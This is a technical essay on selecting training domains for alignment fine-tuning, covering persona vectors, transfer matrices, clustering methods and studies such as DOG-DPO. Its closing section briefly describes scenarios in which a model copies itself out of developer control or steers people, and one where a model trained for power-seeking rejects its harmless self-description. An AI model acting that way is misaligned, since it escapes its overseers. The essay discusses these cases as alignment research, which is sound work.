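The gradient method replaces the activations in step 3 with an estimate of which way training would push the model. For each pair of good and bad answers, it calculates how the activations would have to change to reduce the DPO loss, then averages these directions. A third method briefly fine-tunes one copy of the model toward the value and another away from it, then subtracts one set of weights from the other. The remaining two methods compare only text, one using short descriptions of the values and the other using the good and bad answers.

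Text descriptions had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.05. Liu and colleagues got much better predictions when they applied the same kind of text comparison to the answers. The best methods based on activations reached a correlation of 0.45. Choosing training domains by their names is therefore unreliable, because values that sound alike don't necessarily affect each other in training.

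No method based on similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty can affect privacy differently than training on privacy affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated this ceiling by averaging the two directions and correlating the result with the original matrix. This makes transfer look more symmetric than it is, because each average contains the entry it has to match. The ceiling would be about 0.71 even if the two directions were unrelated, and 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.6 between them. Hunter and colleagues compared the two directions more directly and found a correlation of 0.18 for SFT and 0.56 for RL.

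### What a correlation of 0.45 is good for

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a predictor with a rank correlation of 0.45 will correctly pick the larger of two random entries in the matrix about 65% of the time. A predictor that uses text descriptions would be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Persona vectors predict these effects well enough to help a developer decide which domains to test first. A developer who has ten training runs available can use them to avoid spending three on near-duplicates. But a domain shouldn't be left out of training just because its vector is close to that of a domain already covered, since many such predictions will be wrong. The method also predicts only the order of the effects, so a high similarity doesn't show whether behavior will improve by 30 points or by 3, or whether it will improve at all.

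A predictor can also achieve a high correlation by detecting only one broad change. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how a DPO dataset would change the values of an OLMo model, using only the model's activations on that data, with a correlation of 0.741. But most of the change came from the model refusing less often, so the method had probably detected that shift and little else. Their longer account, *Where do LLM values come from* (2026), describes a case where the prediction failed. In one harmlessness dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. The model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were worse than what it would have written on its own. Before relying on any predictor, a developer should check whether it does better than guessing that refusals will rise or fall.

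Measurements on real models predict transfer better than vectors do. Hunter and colleagues compared several ways to predict the side effects of SFT.

| Source of the prediction | Rank correlation with measured transfer |
|---|---|
| SFT on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
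| Transfer in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

These figures come from different traits and tests than the 0.45, so they don't prove that system prompts work better than persona vectors. But prompting requires no training or access to the model's internals, so it's easy to try first. A developer can tell the model to be unusually cautious, for example, then run the whole set of tests and see what else changes.

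The matrices that Liu and colleagues measured agree even more closely between models. Matrices from any two models trained with the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, even when one model was about four times the size of the other. Matrices from different methods correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same model. A developer can therefore measure transfer on a small model, as long as it is trained with the method intended for the large one. Nobody has shown that the agreement holds between a 7-billion-parameter model and the largest commercial ones.

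Part of the agreement may be unrelated to the choice of training domain. Hunter and colleagues observed that models change in characteristic ways whatever trait the training targets, which they call drift. If caution falls after every kind of fine-tuning, the whole caution column will be negative in every model. Adding a row for training on neutral data and subtracting it from the other rows would remove most of this effect.

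### A map of values, and sets that hold together

The same persona vectors can show which values are related. Liu and colleagues computed them for 266 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Claude, then sorted the values into four clusters. The clusters are attunement (healthy relationships and users' emotional growth), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties), and integrity (professional norms and intellectual honesty).

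To test the map, the researchers checked whether values in the same cluster had similar rows in the measured matrices. The map scored 2.61 standard deviations above a random grouping, compared with 0.95 for a taxonomy built from text descriptions and 1.62 for one that an AI model had sorted using theories of human values. The map therefore matches measured transfer better than either taxonomy, but its cluster boundaries are less certain. When the researchers rebuilt it with a smaller Qwen model, the two sets of clusters agreed only moderately, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, although the underlying similarities between values correlated at 0.82. This makes the distances between values a better guide for developers than the four cluster labels, and subset-selection algorithms can use those distances directly.

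Liu and colleagues also asked whether some sets of values hold together better than others. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the persona vectors of its members. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, with 2,000 preference pairs per value, then tried to steer each model away from its trained values. In one scenario, a user wants a quick yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. They inserted a reply that told the user to go ahead without asking local experts, added the user message "Tell me more," and checked whether the model returned to its trained values or continued like the inserted reply.

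Models trained on more coherent sets of values resisted better, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Coherence measured from text descriptions did not correlate significantly with resistance. The correlation for ordinary sets is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included unusually coherent and incoherent ones. Repetition could also explain the result more simply than harmony between the values. Six similar values may amount to 12,000 examples of nearly the same lesson, and a model trained on more examples of one lesson will be harder to shift.

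Either way, the most coherent set of values consists of near-duplicates, which leave most of the map uncovered. Choosing values for coherence alone would therefore be a mistake, but the measure can help a developer decide between two sets that cover the map equally well.

### Rates inside and outside the trained domain

A matrix entry describes one training run, and a lower learning rate or a smaller dataset would give a different number. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that for a given pair of domains, plotting the rate of a behavior in the untrained domain against its rate in the trained one gives nearly the same line whatever the training settings, and often whatever the model.

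The line appears only after a probit transform. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the probit of a rate p is the z for which Φ(z) = p. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 85%. The relationship is then

probit(rate in the untrained domain) ≈ α + β × probit(rate in the trained domain).

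The intercept α sets the untrained domain's rate when the trained domain is at 50%, and the slope β determines how strongly further training carries over. For example, an invented pair of domains might have α = −0.5 and β = 0.6.

| Rate in trained domain | Probit | −0.5 + 0.6 × probit | Predicted rate outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.90 | 81% |

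Between the last two rows, the trained domain gains 9 points while the untrained one gains about 20. If good behavior follows the same kind of line, fixing the last few failures in a trained domain is worthwhile because it also improves behavior in untrained domains.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other topics such as cooking and home repairs. They ran the same kind of test for sycophancy, training models to agree with whatever the user believes on legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate over a very wide range, along with other settings. In the 14 main pairs of domains, a single line relating the transformed rates inside and outside the trained domain explained about 90% or more of the variation across all five models (R² ≥ 0.9). For sycophancy, the two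 rates were often nearly equal.

Predictions for a new model were weaker. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than always guessing the new model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so a developer could use such a prediction to tell a 30% rate from a 60% rate, but not to show that a dangerous behavior occurs less than 1% of the time.

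Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay or updating fewer parameters in each layer, hardly changed the slope. They reduced spread mainly by making the model learn less in the trained domain too. Changing which layers received updates had a larger effect. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Among runs matched to have almost the same rate in the trained domain, training the last layers typically gave a 28-point lower rate outside that domain when the trained-domain rate was at least 50%. Across all matched runs, including those that had learned little, the typical difference was 2 points.

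These experiments aimed to contain bad behavior, whereas a developer teaching good behavior wants it to spread. For that goal, the results suggest avoiding methods that update only the last layers. They don't show that training only the first layers is better than training the whole model, since the advantage in slope appeared for only some models and topics. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

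The main limit on what a developer can take from the study is that both traits were undesirable. A model that already gives safe advice starts near zero on unsafe advice, while a good habit often starts halfway and needs strengthening. The closest thing to a positive case was a reading-comprehension task, where scores also fell close to straight lines and early layers again gave steeper slopes. But reading comprehension is a skill, so this result is little evidence about values. The persona tests also changed only the topic and stayed within plain question-and-answer chat, where behavior spreads easily, so the slope from chat to tool use is still unknown.

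The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the grader. Of the same half a million answers, 25.4% were unsafe under the study's own grading instructions and 4.3% under the stricter definition used by Betley and colleagues. The rates fell near a line under both definitions, but a developer can't fit the line with one grader and then apply it to rates from another.

### What a full matrix costs

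Preparing the data and grading the answers often takes more resources than training. Training on 40 domains, with three repetitions each, takes 120 runs, or between 40 and 150 hours on one GPU at the speeds that Askin and colleagues reported for small models. But at 4,000 examples per domain, someone has to produce and check 160,000 training examples. Testing every trained copy on 100 prompts from each domain then gives 480,000 answers to grade.

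The number of tests needed to measure how each domain affects every other rises with the square of the number of domains. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a matrix for 309 ordinary language tasks, built by training a small set of add-on weights for each task. Testing each set on every task, mostly with 2,048 examples per test, meant scoring more than 175 million examples. Adding a task later takes much less computation if the developer has kept the trained weights. It requires one new training run, tests of the new model on the old tasks, and tests of the old models on the new task.

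A full matrix covers only one training domain at a time. There are nearly 14 million ways to choose six values out of 49, and the effect of training on six together may differ from their separate effects combined. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) uses gradients from the base model to estimate how well a model fine-tuned on any combination of datasets would perform on ordinary tasks. This takes seconds once the gradients have been computed. The estimates rely on fine-tuning that stays close to the base model, and they predict task performance, so a developer would have to check them against real training runs before using them to predict conduct.

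### Using part of a matrix

A developer can measure some rows and predict the rest. With 40 domains, training on 10 and testing on all 40 fills a quarter of the matrix using a quarter of the training data. The 10 should be far apart, as measured by persona vectors or system prompts, so that they don't all provide the same information. They should also include different formats, because the value matrix contains only conversations.

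The developer can then check the predictor against the measured rows. If it ranks the 390 off-diagonal entries well, the developer can use it to rank those in the missing rows. If it does little better than a neutral control or a guess about refusals, the developer should ignore it and measure more rows. The next runs should test the predictions that would do the most damage if wrong. For example, if the predictor indicates that training on medical advice also covers financial advice, the developer should test this before dropping finance. The developer should also test any sign that a harmless-looking domain makes the model more compliant with dangerous requests.

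Another way to reduce the work is to test each trained copy on only some of the domains. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) does this for benchmark scores, using a new model's results on 1 to 15 tasks to estimate its results on the others. One of its rules for choosing tasks adds the task that is hardest to predict from those already chosen. The same rule could pick test domains, but it would reduce grading, not training. The estimates may also be rough, because Hunter and colleagues found that three clusters of traits explained only about half of the variation in their data.

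After using the matrix to choose a shortlist of domains, the developer should train one model on all of them and compare the result with the predictions, because the single-domain rows don't measure how the domains interact.

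## Grouping candidate domains and picking a subset

Persona vectors and transfer matrices show which domains resemble each other. To build a training set from this information, a developer collects candidate domains, represents each one as a vector, clusters the vectors, selects domains from the clusters, and inspects what the selection left out. Software does the clustering and selection in seconds. Collecting the candidates and inspecting the omissions take longer and matter more, because an algorithm can't select a domain that nobody listed, and a domain's similarity to others doesn't show how dangerous a failure in it would be.

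### Collecting candidates

Usage logs are the obvious place to start. A model can label a sample of conversations by topic, task and format to estimate each domain's share of traffic. But logs only show how people use the current product. If a company has only offered a chatbot, its logs won't include agent tasks such as paying invoices, and users may have stopped asking about subjects where the model was no help.

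To find situations that users rarely bring up, the developer can go through a set of written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and note a few situations in which each principle would be hard to follow. For a principle about privacy, one might be an agent finding a colleague's medical letter while sorting a shared inbox. The developer can draw more situations from a list of foreseen risks, which covers planned products, known attacks and past incidents, including those at other companies.

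Each candidate needs a traffic share, which may be zero, and a rough estimate of the damage a failure would do. The developer should also set aside the test domains now.

### Turning domains into vectors

Which domains count as close depends on the vector used to represent each one. A text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, takes little compute to produce but mostly captures subject matter. The persona vectors that Liu and colleagues tested predict transfer better than descriptions of the values do. For preference data, the developer can subtract the model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. The difference is the direction the pair should push the model.

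A domain's vector can then be the average of the vectors for a few dozen of its examples. If those vectors lie far from their average, the domain is probably too broad and should be split before clustering.

A developer who has measured part of a transfer matrix can skip vectors for those domains and use 1 minus the transfer share as the distance. If training on tutoring produces 80% of the possible improvement in summaries, the distance from tutoring to summaries is 0.2. The distance from summaries to tutoring may be much larger, and some selection methods can't handle distances that differ by direction.

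### Selection by average distance

The k-medoids method chooses k candidates that keep the average distance low. For a selected set S, candidates x with weights w(x), and a distance d, it minimizes

cost(S) = sum over x of w(x) × ( min over s in S of d(x, s) ).

Each unselected candidate joins the cluster of the nearest selected candidate, so the method groups and selects at the same time. The better-known k-means method uses averages as cluster centers. An average may not correspond to any real domain, so the developer then has to take the domain nearest to each center.

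*AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) uses k-medoids to choose which of a model's bad responses to train against. The search starts from a random selection and swaps a selected response for an unselected one whenever this lowers the weighted total distance from each response to the nearest selected one. Worse responses get larger weights because failing to suppress them does more harm. The method assumes that making one response less likely also makes similar responses less likely.

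A simpler version in the same work clusters the responses with k-means and takes the worst-rated one from each cluster. A developer could likewise pick from each cluster the domain where the model behaves worst, rather than the most typical domain. This would focus training on the domains where the model has most to learn, but nobody has compared the two ways of choosing domains.

### Selection by worst distance

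The k-center method minimizes the covering radius, so it considers only the worst-served candidate and ignores traffic completely. Finding the exact answer can take very long for a large pool, so programs often use the farthest-first rule:

1. Select any candidate.
2. Find the candidate that is farthest from its nearest selected one, and add it.
3. Repeat step 2 until k candidates are in the set.

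The resulting radius is at most 2r, where r is the smallest possible radius. If farthest-first left some candidate more than 2r from all k of its picks, those picks would also be more than 2r from each other, because the rule always picks the candidate farthest from its earlier picks. That makes k + 1 candidates, all more than 2r apart. But in the best solution, k circles of radius r cover every candidate, so two of these k + 1 must share a circle and lie at most 2r apart, which is a contradiction.

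The argument for farthest-first's factor-two guarantee requires a distance that is the same in both directions and never longer than a detour through a third point. Transfer shares meet neither condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The developer can still use them to search for the best k-center solution.

For a list of domains, there is little reason to accept an approximation. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 domains from 40, but optimization software can find the best one without trying them all. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017) reports solving a k-center problem with 50,000 images in about six minutes on a desktop processor. The farthest-first approximation is more useful for choosing individual prompts from a pool of millions.

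### Selection by determinant

Another family of methods rewards selected items for being strong and different from each other. Each item i has a strength q, and each pair has a similarity K between 0 and 1 that falls with distance:

K(i, j) = exp( −d(i, j)² / 2σ² ), and L(i, j) = q(i) × q(j) × K(i, j).

σ sets how quickly similarity fades. The goal is to find the set S that maximizes the determinant of L, or in practice its logarithm. For two items of strength 1, the determinant is 1 − K², which is 0.19 for near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 and 1 for unrelated items. With more items, the determinant behaves like a squared volume, which shrinks toward zero when any item is nearly a combination of the others.

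The determinant depends only on the selected items, so it can be large even when an important unselected domain is far from all of them. K-medoids and k-center both measure that distance directly.

### Six domains on a line

Suppose six domains lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10, and their traffic shares are 50%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 4% and 1%. The budget allows training on two of them. The domain at 0 might be everyday advice, and the one at 10 might be an agent that controls a company's bank account.

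| Method | Selected positions | Average distance, weighted by traffic | Worst distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | 0 and 5 | 0.63 | 5 |
| k-center, best solution | 0 and 7 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Farthest-first from 0 | 0 and 10 | 1.12 | 5 |
| Random pair, mean of all 15 | any | 1.71 | 5.2 |

Three other pairs also have a worst distance of 3, but the pair 0 and 7 has the lowest average of the four. Moving the second pick from 5 to 7 raises the average by only 0.10 and brings the bank agent much closer to a trained domain. Farthest-first's worst distance of 5 is within its guarantee, since it is less than twice 3, but it is hardly better than that of a random pair. With equal strengths, the determinant method also picks 0 and 10, because they are the least similar pair.

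The weights can change the result as much as the method does. If the developer considers a failure by the bank agent ten times as serious as its traffic suggests and raises its weight from 0.01 to 0.10, k-medoids switches to 0 and 7. The switch happens at a factor of six, and above fourteen k-medoids picks the bank agent itself.

Random draws from traffic would often miss the bank agent. The chance that 100 draws contain no example of a domain with a 1% share is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. Choosing domains at random from the list instead gives each one the same chance, whatever its traffic. In this example, two random picks include the bank agent a third of the time.

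### Inspecting what was left out

After selection, the developer should list every unselected domain with its distance to the nearest selected one, its traffic share, its potential damage and the model's current behavior there. With 0 and 5 selected, the list would show the bank agent at a distance of 5 with the highest potential damage. Adding it as a third domain reduces the largest distance to 2, the lowest possible with three domains.

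Averages can hide such cases. *Unpredictable Safety*, a 2026 paper that tested open models, found that Gemma 3 complied with 44% of harmful requests overall, but with 8% of those about trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. A developer who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to add surveillance to the training set.

Some domains also look covered when they aren't. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. When trained without four risk topics, it handled three of them about as well as one trained on all the topics, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. A request for the full text of a novel contains none of the usual signs of danger, so it probably has little in common with requests about weapons or fraud, even though a model should refuse all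 of them.

Copyright was also a problem in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), which dropped copyright items from its safety test because even models with full safety training did badly on them. The paper suggests this was probably because the training pool had no good copyright examples. Inspecting the pool could have revealed this gap, which a selection algorithm couldn't have fixed.

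Sener and Savarese let their k-center solver ignore a small number of outliers so that a few strange images wouldn't distort the selection. This makes sense for images, where an outlier is often a bad photograph. In alignment data, an outlier may be the one situation where a mistake could kill people, so a person should review it before the software discards it.

### The coreset bound

Sener and Savarese chose k-center because of a theorem about classifiers. It limits the difference between a model's average loss on a whole pool and its average loss on the selected items. With probability at least 1 − γ,

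difference ≤ r × (λ₁ + λ₂ × L × C) + √( L² × log(1/γ) / 2n ).

Here r is the covering radius, L the largest possible loss, C the number of possible answers, and n the size of the pool. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the model's loss and the probability that a given answer is correct can change from one input to another. The last term shrinks as the pool grows. The number of selected items doesn't appear in the bound, so selecting another item improves it only if that reduces the radius.

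The theorem assumes that the pool is an independent random sample, that the model makes no errors on the selected items, and that both kinds of change are gradual. The most important assumption is that nearby inputs have similar correct answers. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two inputs should get similar answers. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, test models with prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which resembles a request for help with violence but deserves a helpful answer. The assumption also fails for values when the right answer depends on who is asking.

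The bound is useful only if it falls below L, the largest possible loss, and it rarely does. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) shows why. Let Δ be the distance between the two closest inputs with different correct answers. The probability of one of those answers jumps from 0 to 1 over that distance, so λ₂ must be at least 1/Δ. The bound can then be below L only if the radius r is smaller than Δ/C, where C is the number of possible answers. If a model can comply, refuse or ask a question, C is 3, so r must be less than a third of the distance between the two most similar prompts that need different responses.

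Equilbey measured these distances on two sets of images of handwritten digits. A developer would need to select every image to reach the scale that the original bound requires. Even without the factor C, farthest-first needed 54% of one set and at least 87% of the other.

The theorem therefore can't guarantee good behavior in unselected domains. Equilbey found that selections with a smaller radius didn't consistently give better results, so the theorem isn't a reliable guide either. On the larger image set, farthest-first selection gave lower accuracy than random selection when the distance came from raw pixels or from features learned without labels. It had picked isolated images and left most of the pool farther from a selected image than random selection did. But it beat random selection on both image sets when a small network learned a new representation after each round.

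The k-medoids method was more accurate than random selection on both image sets in every setting. Equilbey also proved a version of the bound that uses the average distance instead of the radius. This version drops the factor C and allows errors on the selected items, but it requires each selected item to have one definite correct answer.

Sener and Savarese had found the opposite on three larger image datasets. K-center beat random selection and every other method they tested, while k-medoids did poorly because it missed unusual images. The difference may come from the number of examples, since Sener and Savarese selected thousands of images and Equilbey selected at most 148. A developer choosing 10 or 20 domains is closer to Equilbey's situation. That favors starting with k-medoids, weighted by possible damage as well as traffic, and then adding distant domains by hand.

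### The domain-adaptation bound

An older theorem deals with domains directly. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask how well a classifier trained in a source domain will do in a target domain for which it has no labeled examples. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone new. For a classifier h, the theorem states that

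target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ.

The source error is the share of mistakes that h makes in the domain where it was trained, and ordinary training reduces it.

The divergence measures only the differences between inputs that matter to the kind of classifier in use. It is based on the largest gap between how often two such classifiers disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. A developer can estimate it without task labels by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The divergence is close to 0 if that classifier is wrong about half the time in each domain, and reaches its maximum of 2 if the classifier is always right.

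The sampling term covers the error from estimating the divergence with a limited number of examples. It shrinks as the developer collects more unlabeled inputs and grows with the complexity of the classifiers.

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. In the spam example, it's small if the new user and the old ones agree about what spam is. If they disagree, no amount of training on the old users' email will produce a good filter for the new user.

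Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of source prompts, and a classifier for telling source prompts from target prompts is wrong 45% of the time in each domain. The divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.45 − 0.45) = 0.2, half of which is 0.1. If the best shared rule has a combined error λ of 3%, the target error is at most 2% + 10% + 3% = 15%, ignoring the sampling term. If the two domains need different rules and λ is 60%, the bound rises to 72%, which is almost useless even though the prompts look alike.

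The theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers, so it applies to a language model only by analogy, and it can be far too pessimistic. Tool definitions make it easy to tell agent prompts from chat prompts, so the divergence between them can be close to its maximum, and the bound then allows any amount of error. Yet when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on chats about ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior as an agent almost disappeared. For domain selection, the bound is mainly useful for separating differences in prompts from differences in the rules that domains need. More varied prompts can reduce the divergence, but if the domains need different rules, the training examples have to show when each rule applies.

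### Hand-made clusters in FLAN

Researchers chose training domains by cluster before anyone applied the idea to alignment. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to follow instructions. They sorted 62 existing datasets by hand into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They also wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, some of which reversed the task, such as by asking the model to write a movie review instead of classifying one.

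To test generalization, Wei and colleagues left out a whole cluster of datasets, trained on the others, and measured performance on the missing one. Earlier work had often left out only a single dataset, so a model could train on one translation dataset and be tested on another. They also removed clusters too similar to the test cluster from training. For example, they dropped the paraphrase data when testing whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another.

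FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without seeing any examples of the task. In a separate experiment with three test clusters, average performance rose as the number of training clusters went from one to seven and was still rising at seven, though the sentiment analysis cluster added almost nothing. Instruction training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on unseen tasks, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

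These results support training on many kinds of task but give little guidance on how to choose them. Wei and colleagues added clusters in order of size, not distance, and didn't compare their order with a random one. The tests also measured ability rather than conduct.

### DOG-DPO

The most detailed test of geometric selection for alignment data uses determinants. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, combined five datasets of preference pairs about safety, 259,000 pairs in all, and selected 30,000 of them for DPO. Their method works in five steps:

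1. Represent each pair by the difference between the model's average activations on the preferred response and on the rejected one.
2. Find the 50 directions along which these differences vary most in the largest dataset.
3. For each of the other datasets, find the directions that those 50 miss.
4. Score each pair by how strongly it points along each direction, giving less weight to pairs that are unusual for their dataset.
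5. Build the selected set one pair at a time.

At each step, the method adds the pair i with the highest value of

0.1 × q(i) + 0.9 × [ log det L(S with i) − log det L(S) ],

where q(i) is the overall strength of the pair and L is the matrix defined earlier. (A tiny constant added to L keeps the logarithm finite.) The separate directions in step 3 keep the largest dataset, which supplies half of all the pairs, from determining everything.

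The researchers trained two small models on each selection. They measured robustness as the average share of attacks that failed across four jailbreak tests, and utility as the average score on one test of truthfulness and one of toxic language. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B robustness | Llama-3.2-3B utility | Gemma-3-1B robustness | Gemma-3-1B utility |
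|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 41.0 |
| 30,000 random pairs | 81.1 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 43.5 |
| 30,000 pairs by k-means | 89.8 | 57.0 | 74.9 | 48.7 |
| 30,000 pairs by DOG-DPO | 96.6 | 57.6 | 77.3 | 47.1 |
| All 259,000 pairs | 97.7 | 60.3 | 74.4 | 45.9 |

On the Llama model, random selection achieved 28% of the robustness gain from the full data, k-means 66% and DOG-DPO 95%. The model refused about 16% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous after any of the four kinds of training, up from 13% before, so DOG-DPO did not simply teach it to refuse more. Selecting the data and training on it took less than a sixth of the time needed to train on the full data.

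The advantage of clustering disappeared on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers trained by updating only a small set of added weights. Attacks in the four tests succeeded an average of 5.3% of the time after random selection and 5.7% after k-means. DOG-DPO still did better, at 2.2%. The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences in any of these results may be due to chance.

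It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from diversity. When Zhang and colleagues selected pairs by strength alone, the success rate of one jailbreak test rose from 10.5% to 25.5%, which suggests diversity matters a great deal. But another version without the determinant ranked pairs by two separate strength scores and reached 96.1% robustness on the smaller Llama model, almost the same as the full method. With only 10,000 pairs, the full method's lead over this version grew to 5 points, so diversity may matter most when few pairs are selected.

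### Comparisons with random selection

Random selection is hard to beat when the pool is already diverse. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared methods for choosing 10,000 general instruction-following examples, and none consistently beat random selection by more than 1% on average. *Chasing Random* (2024) reached a similar conclusion across datasets, budgets and tests, and found that selection often used more resources than training on everything.

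The result can change with larger pools. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) used millions of examples and found that a method called RDS beat random selection even when both used the same amount of compute.

Safety data shows both patterns. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, which tends to weaken a model's safety training, and added a few safety examples to prevent this. They tried three ways of choosing the examples: at random, in equal numbers from each category of harm, and by closeness to the center of each category. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the average was 2.37.

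| Safety examples added | Random | Equal numbers per category | Closest to category centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Choosing by category helped most at 150 examples and made almost no difference at 500, probably because a random sample of that size already contained plenty of examples from every category. The most central examples did better than random ones when there were few examples but worse when there were more, perhaps because they were too alike. A developer who trains on hundreds of examples per cluster should therefore spread them across the cluster instead of taking only the most central.

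In all these comparisons, random selection drew from a pool that someone had already assembled to be broad, an advantage that a random sample of raw traffic lacks.

Methods that use a validation set to select training data have a related weakness. In *Coresets from Trajectories*, Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025) score training images by how closely their loss rises and falls with the average loss on a validation set, and keep the highest-scoring ones. On two standard image datasets, the results were better than those of methods that need more compute, or within 1% of them. Their theoretical guarantee weakens as the validation set becomes less representative of the real target, and the lowest-scoring images tended to be atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. If a developer used last month's chats as the validation set, rare but dangerous situations could likewise score low and be dropped from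 the training data.

### The test that nobody has published

None of these studies shows whether choosing domains by cluster improves behavior in the domains left out. A direct test would cluster a list of domains, train one model on a selection from the clusters and another on a random selection of the same size, and compare their behavior in clusters that neither selection included. No published study appears to have done this for alignment. DOG-DPO comes close, but it selected individual pairs from all five datasets and tested resistance to attacks, not behavior in domains left out of training.

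A few experiments cover parts of the test. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a way to restore safety to fine-tuned models, using 18 training domains. In one experiment, the researchers left out four categories of these domains, one at a time. Leaving out the instruction-following category raised the rate of harmful answers in held-out domains from 0.05% to 4.88%. Leaving out any other category raised it to 0.15% at most. This suggests that some parts of the training data matter far more than others. However, the instruction-following category contained six domains, while the others contained two or three each. Without a test that removes six domains at random, we can't tell how much of the increase came from the category and how much from the number of domains removed.

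*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its method uses a reference model trained on harmful data to decide which tokens to leave out of fine-tuning. The method still preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples about privacy and the reference model had seen none. But the researchers tested this with only one category, which they picked by hand.

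A developer could run the direct test on a small model. From 40 candidate domains, the developer would reserve 10 at random for testing, then choose 10 of the remaining 30 by k-medoids. The developer would compare this selection with five random selections of 10, since a single random one might do well by chance. Every selection should have the same number of examples and the same training settings, as *CLIVO* (2026) required when comparing ways to choose data for models that handle images and text. Three training runs for each selection would make 18 runs in total. With 400 examples per domain, they would take 6 to 23 hours on one GPU at the speeds Askin and colleagues reported.

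The comparison should include the worst reserved domain as well as the average, because a method could improve one and harm the other. If k-medoids does no better than the random selections on either measure, the developer can choose domains at random from the list and spend the time finding candidates missing from it.

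## How many domains are needed, and what the examples must teach

After shortlisting domains, a developer still has to decide how many to use. Some researchers expect breadth itself to produce generalization, so they favor covering as many domains as the budget allows. Others expect a few domains to be enough if the examples teach a general trait or principle. With a budget of 10,000 examples, a developer who takes the first view might write 250 for each of 40 domains, while one who takes the second might write 2,500 for each of four and work harder on the content of the answers.

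### The case for breadth

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd argues for breadth with an analogy from his years in a lab that trained neural networks to recognize objects. Suppose a network has learned to recognize forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new to it but falls between the examples it was trained on. A six-tined fork is outside the trained range in one respect, and the network may well get it wrong. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table, is outside the range in several respects. Herd compares this last case to training a model as a chatbot and hoping it will behave well while running the world.

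To broaden the data, Herd would add kinds of decisions that chat data leaves out. For example, a user might argue persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster, or the model might notice that it could steer the people around it toward a world most of them would prefer. Herd would also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the length and setting of the prompt. In 2016, robotics researchers similarly varied the colors, lighting and furniture in simulated rooms so that a flight controller trained only in simulation would work in real rooms.

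These unusual decisions would make up only a small share of the data, so the proposal resembles adding distant domains to reduce the covering radius. Herd admits that little research has tested the proposal on alignment, and warns that it could fail if the new examples contradict the rest of training. If most of a model's training rewards power-seeking, but a final stage teaches it to describe itself as a harmless assistant, a model that reasons well may conclude that the description is wrong.

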